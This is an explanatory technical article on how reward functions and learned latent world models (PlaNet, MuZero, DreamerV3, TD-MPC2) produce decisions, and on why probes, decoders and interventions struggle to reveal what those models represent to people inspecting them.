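# How reward functions steer decisions in learned latent spaces, and why this is hard to inspect

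## How an embedding, a prediction and a reward produce an action

Many AI systems that act in games, in simulators or through robots choose their actions by predicting the results. A neural network turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second network predicts how different actions would change the embedding. A reward function scores each predicted future, and the system takes the first action in the highest-scoring one. Researchers call the two networks together a world model, and the set of all possible embeddings the latent space.

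A person can print every embedding, prediction and score, but these numbers are hard to interpret because training sets them without labelling what they stand for. Someone who finds 0.83 in the fortieth position of an embedding cannot tell from that number whether it represents the height of a cup, the brightness of the table or a mixture of the two. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compact latent model may control a robot efficiently while obscuring the physical structure that people need for inspection.

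The term "control problem" has different meanings in two fields. In control theory, it means choosing actions that bring a system to a goal at the least cost. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the textbook case, the linear quadratic regulator. The state s of a machine changes linearly with the action a, each time step costs sᵀQs + aᵀRa, and the best action is a linear function of the state, a = −Ks. The matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R sets the penalty for effort. Minimizing the cost is the same as maximizing the reward if the reward is minus the cost. An engineer who writes Q by hand can interpret it because the entries of s are quantities such as an angle or a speed.

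In AI safety, the control problem is to make a capable system do what its overseers want, even though the goal they wrote down may leave out things they care about. A planner can solve control theory's problem perfectly, by finding the plan that scores best under the reward function, and still fail its overseers because the reward function omitted something. Such an omission is harder to spot in a learned latent space, because the reward function depends on coordinates that nobody chose, and nobody can read it the way the engineer reads Q.

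### From observation to action

Write o for an observation and enc for the encoder, the network that produces the embedding z. Write f for the predictor, which takes an embedding and an action a and returns the next embedding z':

z = enc(o)

z' = f(z, a)

The encoder often takes in recent history along with the latest image, because a single image does not show how fast objects are moving or what has gone out of view. The embedding is also distinct from the true state of the environment, and Zhu stresses that the two need not correspond one-to-one.

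To look further ahead, the system feeds each predicted embedding back into f. Starting from z₀ = enc(o), a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, a_H yields z₁ = f(z₀, a₁), then z₂ = f(z₁, a₂), and so on up to z_H. This is a rollout. Only z₀ comes from an observation, so an error at one step passes into all the later ones. A reward head r, usually a small network, then reads a predicted reward off each embedding, and the planner looks for the action sequence with the largest total:

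choose a₁, …, a_H to maximise r(z₁) + r(z₂) + … + r(z_H)

Some systems minimise a cost instead. LeWorldModel, for example, minimises the distance to a goal embedding. Either way, the system usually carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, takes a new observation and searches again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

The value of a state is the total future reward the system can expect from it, whereas the reward head predicts the reward for a single step. A policy is a rule or network that maps a state directly to an action, without a search.

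Accurate predictions do not guarantee good actions. Zhu gives the extreme case of an encoder that maps every observation to the same constant, so the predictor can be perfect while the embedding is useless for any decision. Zhou (2026) reports a subtler failure in *Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models*. In one task, a small grid world, the agent sees a cue to the location of its goal but needs that cue only later. A model trained only on prediction kept its error on future observations below 0.01 for 20 steps of rollout, but its predicted embedding lost information about the goal. Over those steps, the accuracy of a linear readout in recovering the goal from that embedding fell from 95% to 42%, and the error in the planner's final choice rose from 0.05 to 0.55.

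### How the cross-entropy method searches

With continuous actions there are infinitely many sequences to compare, so a planner has to sample. The cross-entropy method, or CEM, is one common way to do it. PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained on simulated control tasks from images alone, is an early and clear example. At every decision its planner goes through these steps:

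1. It sets up a bell curve over actions for each of the next 12 time steps, with mean zero and variance one.
2. It draws 1,000 action sequences from these curves.
3. It rolls each sequence out through the predictor and adds up the rewards that the reward head reads off the predicted embeddings.
4. It keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals and refits the mean and spread of the curves to them.
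5. It repeats the drawing, scoring and refitting until it has done ten rounds, then returns the mean of the curve for the first time step as the action.

After the next observation, the planner discards its curves and starts again from step 1, so each decision uses 10,000 candidate sequences and about 120,000 predicted embeddings. The chosen action is an average over the last 100 sequences kept, so the model may never have scored exactly that action. The planner never needs to draw an image of any future it considers, because the reward head works on embeddings. PlaNet has a decoder that turns embeddings back into images, but uses it only in training. A person who wants to see the futures behind a decision has to run the decoder separately.

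Hafner and colleagues also ran the same planner on the true simulator instead of the learned model, which helps separate the planner's faults from the model's. On a reaching task, PlaNet scored 832 and the planner with the true simulator scored 964, so the learned model probably caused much of PlaNet's shortfall. On a running task, the scores were 662 and 656, respectively.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports that essentially all recent latent-planning systems use CEM, a related sampler named MPPI, plain gradient descent or a close variant. Its own method replaces the hand-written search with a trained network. The network needs 9 rollouts per decision where CEM used 9,000, and it matched or beat the existing planners in three simulated domains. But its decisions are harder to trace, because CEM's rule for improving a plan takes a few lines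 that a person can read, while the network's rule is another set of learned weights.

### Where the reward enters

Designers can add reward to such a system in three places, and what an inspector can find depends on which ones they use.

The reward can train the representation. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, arranges world models along a spectrum. At one end are models that learn to reconstruct the whole observation, and further along are models that keep only what reward and value require, such as MuZero, which is trained only to predict reward, value and moves. Kim's central point is that an embedding can be good enough for predicting observations and still drop distinctions that change the reward, and that an embedding good enough for control can drop details needed to reconstruct the observation. If nothing in training pushed the encoder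 to keep the colour of a wall, the embedding may not contain that colour, in which case no tool will find it there.

The reward head can score predicted futures at decision time, as in PlaNet. This use is best suited to tracing because the scores help determine which action the system chooses. Replacing the reward head changes those choices immediately, without retraining.

Developers can instead use the reward only to train a policy. In this arrangement, as Zhu describes it, the policy proposes actions inside imagined rollouts, a reward predictor or some other evaluator scores the results, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy. The Dreamer agents, which came after PlaNet, work this way, and Sommer and Schilling note that they do not plan through their world model when they act. The action is the policy's output for the current embedding. An inspector can still run the reward head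 on a predicted future and get a number, but that number played no part in the decision, and editing the head after training would not change the agent's actions. Developers mostly use reward models for language models in the same way, to train a model that then answers without them.

PlaNet uses reward to score its plans. Reward also helps shape its embeddings, because the training loss includes a term for predicting reward alongside the term for reconstructing images.

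### Three plans and two reward heads

A toy case shows how much a planner's choice depends on the reward head. Suppose the planner has rolled out three plans, which end at the predicted embeddings A, B and C, and scores only these end points. Each embedding has two coordinates, x and y, and the reward head computes a weighted sum of them.

| Plan | Predicted embedding (x, y) | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0, 1) |
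|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

With weights (1, 0) the planner picks A, and with weights (0, 1) it picks B. The encoder, the predictor and the three futures are the same in both cases. Suppose x happens to track how far a delivery robot has carried a parcel, and y how much room it leaves to the people around it. Under weights (1, 0), the planner correctly solves the control theory problem of maximizing its reward, but it ignores how much room people have. An overseer who cares about those people still has the problem of getting the robot to act as intended.

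If the weight on x stays at 1 and the weight on y rises from zero, the choice switches from plan A to plan B when the weight on y passes one third. At 0.3, plan A wins by 2 to 1.9. At 0.4, plan B wins by 2.2 to 2. Someone who knows the three embeddings and the weight on x, and sees the system choose A, can conclude that the weight on y is at most one third. They can't tell whether it is 0.3, zero or negative, because the system would choose A in each case.

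### Probes and interventions

A probe tests whether an embedding contains a quantity that people care about. The researcher freezes the network, collects embeddings for many observations along with the true value of the quantity, and trains a small model to predict that value from the embedding. For the usual linear probe, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction such as a class label. High accuracy means that the information is present, but low accuracy may mean either that it is missing or that the probe is too weak to find it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes the risk that a more powerful probe will work out features that the network itself does not use.

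To probe PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues froze its dynamics model and trained small networks to predict the simulator's true positions, velocities and rewards. The networks recovered most of this information, even from rollouts longer than the planning horizon.

An embedding can contain a quantity that the system does not use. In the toy case, a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers y from every embedding without error, but if the reward head has weights (1, 0), y has no influence on the choice. A researcher can test this with an intervention, which means changing something inside the system and watching whether the behaviour changes. Setting y to zero in all three embeddings leaves the scores at 2, 1 and 0. Raising x in plan C from 0 to 3 makes the planner switch to C.

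Trained networks can also contain information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, fairly simple networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Accuracy was hardly any higher, at 80 to 83%, for models trained on an equal amount of ordinary, mixed data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, probes reached only 60 to 63% on models that started from random vectors. A robot planner built on a pretrained image encoder could well inherit unused information too.

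Interventions have sometimes confirmed what probes suggested. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. Probes can reconstruct the board from its activations, and when researchers edit those activations, the predicted moves shift to fit the altered board. The network's own variable for a square is closer to "mine or theirs" than to "black or white", which a researcher could miss by probing only for colour. But in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could read an agent's decisiveness in a grid world very well from one of its representations, yet editing that representation did not reliably steer the agent's actions. This result covers only the layers and kinds of edit tested. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a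 few directions, to separate features used only by the probe from those the model also used. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

An intervention needs controls, because a large enough change in any direction may disturb a network. For world models, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The edit must change the whole later rollout as intended, not only an immediate readout, and its effect must be distinguishable from those of random edits, wrong-target edits and no edit.

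Even a well-controlled intervention supports a claim only about the outcome that the researcher measured. *Reading the Room* (2026) studied a direction in the states of a recurrent world model that tracks what it calls confusion. On a pole-balancing task, the value along this direction correlated positively with the gap between imagined and real trajectories (0.39) and with overestimates of imagined reward (0.48). Subtracting the direction flipped one of the agent's decisions, a routing choice, in 82% of cases, compared with an average of 25% for random directions. The direction therefore affected that choice, but it did not cause the unreliable predictions it tracked, so editing it would not improve them.

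### Why choices do not fix the meaning of a coordinate

We can describe each embedding by two new numbers, u = x + y and v = y. Plan A becomes (2, 0), B becomes (4, 3) and C becomes (1, 1). A new reward head with weights (1, −1) gives the scores 2 − 0 = 2, 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0. The earlier head with weights (1, 0) gave the same scores, so the planner still picks A.

Someone reading the new system's weights would conclude that v lowers the reward. In the old system, the same quantity is called y and has a weight of zero. Both weights are arithmetically correct. The weight on v has to be −1 because u now contains a share of y, which the head must subtract. A coordinate's weight therefore means little unless you know what all the other coordinates contain.

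Zhou proves the general case. Take any invertible matrix M and change every part of the system to match:

new encoder: M·enc(o)

new predictor: M·f(M⁻¹z, a)

new reward head: r(M⁻¹z)

If the old embedding at some step is z, the new one is Mz. The new predictor undoes M, applies the old f and reapplies M, so the next embedding is also M times the old one, and by induction the same is true at every step of the rollout. The reward head undoes M before scoring, so every action sequence gets the same score as before. Given the same random draws, CEM therefore keeps the same 100 sequences and returns the same action. If the old head is a weighted sum with weights w, the new weights are (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which turns (1, 0) into (1, −1) in the example. The same argument works for any invertible function, although the new head may no longer be a weighted sum.

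So no record of a system's choices or scores, however long, can show what a single coordinate stands for. An inspector also needs outside information, such as known facts about the scene, which a probe learns to predict from the embeddings. A probe can still work after the change of coordinates because its weights can change to match, as the reward head's do. It therefore makes more sense to look for directions in the latent space than to examine coordinates one at a time. The argument does not extend to systems that score a plan by its straight-line distance to a goal embedding, because stretching the space changes distances. Sommer and Schilling prove that two equally exact world models can rank the same two goals differently by distance.

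This freedom applies only once a system has finished learning. During learning, its coordinates can affect how well the predictor and the reward head learn. Zhou gave two models the same information about which histories call for different behaviour. One was trained so that an extra decoder could recover this information, and the other so that the distances between its embeddings reflected it. In the grid world, the decoder recovered the information well (a rank correlation of 0.91). But when the goal was in a corner never used in training, the model with the decoder planned successfully 51% of the time, compared with 80% for the other model. The decoder also added parameters and its own training signal, so the comparison does not show that geometry caused the difference.

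Training can also narrow the choice of coordinates. LeJEPA, a method that learns embeddings without reconstructing images, recovers the underlying variables of a scene up to a linear map if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that if the map is a rotation and the costs do not depend on rotation, planning in the learned space gives the same plan and value as planning in the true space. But a person who reads the embedding may still find position, speed and contact blended in every coordinate. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a training method meant to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign, so that a monitor could watch one factor at a time.

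## MuZero, a model trained only to predict reward, value and moves

MuZero, a game-playing agent that DeepMind presented in 2019 and described in *Nature* a year later, learns embeddings that only have to support predictions of the reward, the value and the move that a search would choose. The embeddings don't have to match a board, a screen or a physical state, whereas some other training methods try to recover each variable of a scene separately. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of the rules and MuZero had none. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%, compared with 1,920% for the best earlier agent.

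### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero has three learned functions:

z₀ = h(o)

(r, z') = g(z, a)

(p, v) = f(z)

Here h is the encoder, and g combines the predictor with a reward head. The function f consists of two more heads, which use the embedding to compute a probability p for each possible move and a value v.

PlaNet compares whole action sequences, whereas MuZero grows a tree of moves. Engineers call the procedure Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is z₀, each branch is a move, and each node holds a predicted embedding. MuZero runs 800 simulations for each decision in board games and 50 in Atari. One simulation goes as follows:

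1. Starting at the root, it follows the most promising branch at each node until it reaches a branch that it has not yet explored.
2. It runs g once to predict the reward and the embedding at the end of that branch, and f once to predict the move probabilities and value there.
3. It goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count N(a) of every branch it used, and updates each branch's average score Q(a) with the predicted rewards below it plus the discounted value of the new node.

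The most promising branch is the one with the largest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where P(a) is the predicted probability of the move, N is the total number of visits to all the branches at that node, and c stays close to 1.25 in searches of this size. Suppose N is 100. Move A has 80 visits, a probability of 0.7 and an average score of 0.50, which gives 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61. Move B has 20 visits, a probability of 0.3 and an average of 0.45, which gives 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.63. The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average so far. When the search ends, MuZero samples its move according to the visit counts at the root.

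Reward influences MuZero's choice of move through the reward predicted at each step and the value predicted at the end of each search path. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), so nearly all of that influence comes through the predicted value.

An inspector can save the whole search tree and see which replies the search considered and how each one changed the averages. But the tree's nodes do not contain board positions, and some do not correspond to any legal position, because the program removes illegal moves only at the root, where it can query the real game. Further down, the search can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after the game has ended.

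### What the training loss leaves out

To train MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a stretch of a recorded game, encoded its first position and fed the moves actually played through g for five steps. At each step they compared the predicted reward with the reward received, and the predicted move probabilities with the share of visits that a search had given to each move. They compared the predicted value with the final result in board games. In Atari they used the rewards over the next several steps plus a later value estimate from the search. The loss was

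sum over the steps of (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

MuZero's loss has no term for reconstructing images, as PlaNet's does, and it doesn't compare a predicted embedding with the encoding of the real next observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues considered this an advantage because it greatly reduces the information the model has to keep and predict.

### Two situations with one embedding

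The theory behind this choice is called value equivalence. It rests on the Bellman update, which takes a policy and a function v that assigns a number to every state, and looks one step ahead:

updated v(s) = expected value of r + γ · v(s')

The policy picks the action, r is the reward that follows, s' is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for given sets of policies and functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a model can be value equivalent to the environment while ignoring aspects of it unrelated to the task.

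Suppose a warehouse robot faces two aisles, and a person is standing in one of them. Going down either aisle delivers the parcel, earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Waiting earns nothing and leaves the scene unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the best total reward after each first action is:

| Where the person stands | Take the left aisle | Take the right aisle | Wait once, then deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
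| Left aisle | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right aisle | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Because the two rows are identical, the encoder can map both situations to a single embedding z without raising any term of MuZero's loss, as long as the search also treats the two aisles alike. The merged model gives correct Bellman updates for all policies and functions that treat the two situations alike, but fails for some others. For example, if a function assigns 0 when the person is on the left and 5 when the person is on the right, the correct update for waiting is 0 in the first situation and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in the second, but the merged model must return the same number for both.

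An inspector can't tell from z which aisle the person is in, because z is the same in both situations. Even the most powerful probe gives the same answer for both, so it is right half the time if they are equally common. A decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error would draw the average of the two scenes, with a faint person in each aisle.

Replacing the reward head does not help either. Suppose an overseer adds a penalty of 5 for entering the aisle where the person is, so the correct scores are −4 for that aisle and 1 for the other. A new head that takes only z as input can't distinguish the aisles, and if the overseer fits it by least squares, it will score both at −1.5. Waiting scores 0, so the robot waits forever, even though one aisle is always safe.

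MuZero's loss allows this kind of merger but does not require it. An agent may still retain the person's position, just as the sentence encoders in the earlier probing experiment retained tense. Researchers have to run experiments on a trained agent to find out what it retained.

### How well the model predicts plans the agent would not choose

If MuZero's training worked perfectly, its model would at least predict rewards correctly for the policies it needs to compare. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 30 agents trained to balance a pole (Cart Pole), 30 trained to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 trained to play the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, the researchers added up the discounted rewards that the model predicted along its rollout and compared the sum with the true simulator's total.

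For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily as the rollout approached the length used in training, which was 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout. He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave large errors for the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits the models' use for finding better policies.

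In a second experiment, He and colleagues measured how this affects planning. They replaced the value head with random rollouts inside the model, so that the search depended on predicted rewards, and compared search in MuZero's model with search in the true simulator. They ran the search with and without the learned move probabilities. Without these probabilities, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search in the simulator. With them, planning improved on the agent's raw policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the move probabilities kept the search on paths where the model's predictions were more accurate.

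When MuZero rejects an alternative, the low score in its search tree helps explain the choice, because the search used that score. But the score is poor evidence of what would have happened, since the model is worst at predicting the alternatives the agent rarely takes. An overseer who wants to know whether a safer plan would also have worked needs to test it in the real environment or a trusted simulator.

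The three tasks are small and deterministic, and the full MuZero system can do better than these stripped-down versions. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's search matched search with a perfect model even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times the search time used in training. That search kept both the value head and the move probabilities. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) report that two other agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, can also earn high reward with inaccurate predictions.

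### Pictures of imagined positions

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues tried to show what the nodes of MuZero's search tree represent. They trained MuZero with an added decoder on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For the Atari games, they weighted the decoder's error 25 times as heavily as in the board games and added a term that pulled each predicted embedding towards the encoding of the real next screen. The Go agent with a decoder had an Elo rating of 1,089, with the ordinary version's rating fixed at 1,000. In Breakout, the agent scored 359 with the decoder and 383 without it.

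In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves but blurry by the 20th. The decoded Atari screens were worse, especially for small moving objects. All the agents were trained on rollouts of only five steps, and the Atari screens diverged from the real ones beyond that length.

Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree. Legal positions came out clearly, but illegal ones, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, were blurred. In one branch, the search continued after Black had won and gave White five in a row as well. The predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Over 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about 10 imagined moves past the end of the game. A node's predicted value can therefore be correct even when the node matches no position that could occur in a game.

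Averaging may explain how MuZero plays well despite blurred predictions. In Go, single value predictions grew less accurate with depth, but the average over 15 or 30 successive predictions had a much smaller error, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no real difference, though the errors stayed within a fixed range. Guei and colleagues argue that the search will settle on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows. They base this condition on their measurements but do not prove that MuZero meets it. With larger searches, play improved in Go and Gomoku and stayed the same in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, so averaging apparently did not remove enough error there.

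The pictures are imperfect evidence about MuZero itself because the decoder's error helped train the encoder, which encouraged it to keep visual detail that an ordinary MuZero agent may drop. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that also training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate without qualitatively changing its behaviour. But agents can behave alike and still have different embeddings. In the warehouse example, an agent that encodes the person's position can act identically to one that discards it. A better test would be to freeze an ordinary MuZero agent and train the decoder afterwards.

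A decoder can also miss information that an embedding contains. In Breakout, the decoded screen lacked the ball even when the embedding came straight from a real screen. The agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done without tracking the ball, so the embedding almost certainly contained the ball's position in some form. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out probably added little to the decoder's error.

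### Recovering a world model from policies or values

Two theoretical results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They show that, under certain conditions, how an environment works can be inferred from an agent's behaviour or values, even if nobody trained the agent to model the environment.

According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026), which Richens co-wrote, the theorem in *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) shows that an agent's policies approximately determine the environment's dynamics if they are nearly optimal for a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. The agent must be competent at d·n²·m goals, where d is the depth of the goals, n the number of states and m the number of actions. With 100 states, 4 actions and goals of depth 10, that is 400,000 goals. The theorem does not cover continuous environments.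 MuZero falls well outside its assumptions because each agent learns a single goal, winning or scoring in one game.

Letcher and colleagues start from Q-values. Q(s, a, g) is the total discounted reward that the agent predicts for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In a finite environment, exact Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a, g) = sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) · M(s', g)

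where P(s' | s, a) is the probability of reaching s', and M(s', g) is the reward on arriving there plus γ times the value of being there. Reinforcement learning normally searches for the Q-values that fit the environment. Letcher and colleagues hold the Q-values fixed and search for the P that fits them, a procedure they call P-learning.

Suppose an action can lead to state X or state Y. For goal 1, M is 0.9 in both states, so Q is 0.9 wherever the action leads and can't be used to infer the outcome. For goal 2, M is 0.5 in X and 0.2 in Y. If Q for goal 2 is 0.5, the action leads to X. If Q is 0.41, the outcome is random, and solving 0.5p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.41 gives a 70% chance of X.

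The number of goals required depends on how random the environment is. In a finite, deterministic environment, one goal is enough for almost any choice of reward function. If actions can have random outcomes, almost any set of reward functions is enough if it includes at least as many goals as there are states. Fewer are enough when each action can lead to only a few states. Letcher and colleagues also show that extra policies or discount rates can't in general replace extra goals.

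These theorems are compatible with value equivalence because they cover only "almost every" reward function, meaning one whose numbers are drawn at random for each state, so that no two states tie exactly. People usually write reward functions with many exact ties. The warehouse reward doesn't depend on the person, so you can't tell from the Q-values whether the person changes aisles while the robot waits. Go has even more ties, because under perfect play without discounting, every position has the value of a win, a draw or a loss, and a vast number of positions share each value.

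Adding a little random noise to the reward in each state would break the ties, and Letcher and colleagues prove that this works when the Q-values are exact. When the Q-values are approximate, the size of the gaps between states matters. Let Δ be the smallest difference in M between any two states, summed over the goals. In a deterministic environment with m actions and discount factor γ, their proof guarantees exact recovery if the error in the Q-values, summed the same way, is below Δ / (2(1 + γm)). If X and Y were the only states in the example, Δ would be 0.3, so with γ = 0.9 and two actions the error would have to be below about 0.05. Noise small enough to leave the agent's behaviour unchanged would create much smaller gaps, so the Q-values would have to be much more accurate.

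P-learning often worked in experiments even when the theorems did not guarantee it. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-joint arm to four positions. The agents' Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered dynamics had an error of only 0.00012. Using only the recovered model, they trained new policies for goals the agents had never practised, including reaching a set joint velocity. The new policies came close to the best possible scores. For an auditor, this means an agent's Q-values can contain enough information to pursue goals well outside its training.

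P-learning gives an auditor a usable procedure, with published code, for small simulated systems. The auditor chooses how to describe the states, such as by joint angles, and gets the answer in those terms, which avoids the problem of unlabelled coordinates. But the method needs the agent's Q-values and policy for each goal. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it on very large finite environments, and their results do not extend to partially observable environments or to agents that do not learn Q-values.

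When several solutions fit the Q-values equally well, the basic version of P-learning, where P is a table of probabilities, returns the one closest to its starting guess, so part of the result may come from the auditor's own assumption. Agreement between two agents is also weak evidence that a recovered model is accurate. In a car-driving task, the models recovered from two agents, one trained on positions and the other on velocities, were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

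A recovered model also doesn't show that the network uses anything like it to choose actions, since P-learning fits the model from outside. P-learning can show what an agent's values imply about the world, but because the auditor has to supply the reward function, it can't be used to detect that the agent is pursuing a different goal from the one its designers wrote down.

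## DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which earn high reward with inaccurate predictions

Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are trained by comparing their predicted embeddings with what the agent sees next, so an inspector should be able to learn more from their predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested those predictions on three simple physics tasks. Both agents could earn high reward from camera images, but within a few steps their predicted embeddings were a poor match for the embeddings of what happened.

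### How each agent uses reward

DreamerV3, like PlaNet, learns to reconstruct images and predict rewards from its embeddings. It computes an embedding in two ways. When it receives an image, it combines the image with a memory of earlier steps. When it simulates future steps, it has no image, so it predicts the embedding from the memory and the action alone. Training makes the two embeddings more similar.

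Like the earlier Dreamer agents, DreamerV3 uses reward only to train a policy inside imagined rollouts, and it doesn't run these rollouts when it acts. The rollouts start from the embeddings of recorded observations and normally last 15 steps. A value network estimates the reward beyond that point.

TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Its predictor learns to match the embedding that the encoder gives to the real next observation, while other networks learn to predict reward and value and to propose actions. Before each action it searches with MPPI, the sampler related to CEM, and uses the policy's proposals as some of its candidates. In the standard configuration it looks three steps ahead and scores a plan by

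r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³v

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the predicted rewards and v is the predicted value of the situation after the third step.

Most of this score usually comes from v. Suppose γ is 0.99. Plan A has predicted rewards of 0.1 at each step and a final value of 40, which gives a score of 39.1. Plan B has rewards of 0.3 and a final value of 38, which gives 37.8. TD-MPC2 chooses A, but an inspector who read only the predicted rewards would expect it to choose B, which has three times as much predicted reward over the planned steps.

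*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamerV3 learned over 150 tasks with one configuration, and that a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters learned 80.

### What a faithful world model would do

Let T(s, a) be the state that really follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and let e(s) be the embedding that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

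f(e(s), a) = e(T(s, a)) for every state and action

e(s) ≠ e(s′) for any two different states s and s′

The first condition requires that predicting the next embedding gives the same result as taking the real step and encoding the resulting state. The second requires that no two states share an embedding, so the encoder loses no information. The warehouse model that merged the two aisles breaks the second condition, although it is value equivalent for the delivery task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose the stricter definition because they want a world model that people could reuse for any task defined on the same states.

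To measure the first condition they introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode, feed the recorded actions through the predictor for H steps, and compare the result with the embedding that the encoder produces from the real observations up to that step. Over many episodes,

LRC(H) = 1 − (total squared prediction error) / (total squared deviation from the average embedding)

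Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, and its real values after ten steps in four episodes are 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 20. Predictions of 1, 2, 4 and 5 have a total squared error of 2, so the LRC is 90%. Predicting 3 every time gives 0%, and worse predictions give a negative LRC.

A high LRC does not establish the second condition, since an encoder that discards almost everything can produce embeddings that are easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to recover positions and velocities from the frozen embeddings. LRC's formula also gives more weight to coordinates that vary more, so stretching the latent space can change any score below 100% without changing any decision. This makes scores for agents with different latent spaces only roughly comparable.

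The researchers first tried these measures on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright and keep it there. Their planner used the true simulator, so they could add faults one at a time. When they added noise to the simulator's predictions, LRC and reward fell together, while probes still recovered the state perfectly. When they kept the predictions exact and added noise to the encoder, reward could stay high even as LRC collapsed. A low LRC can thus come from errors in either the predictions or the encoder.

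### The CartPole results

The main experiment covered CartPole, a pendulum that the agent must swing up, and a two-joint arm that must reach a target. For each task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four copies of each agent from camera images and four from the simulator's true state, which includes velocities. They also included LeWorldModel, which learns without reward. For each task, they measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each, in which random actions moved the system through a wide range of states.

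In CartPole, agents given the true state predicted well. When agents instead received a single image plus the true velocities of the cart and pole, the LRC at 10 steps was 63.8% for DreamerV3 and 29.6% for TD-MPC2.

| Agent | Input | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
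| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

The two versions of TD-MPC2 in the table earned almost the same reward, so nobody could have used their scores to tell which one predicted more accurately. After 30 steps, which is less than a second of simulated time, one version's predictions were mostly right, while the other's were hardly better than always predicting the average embedding.

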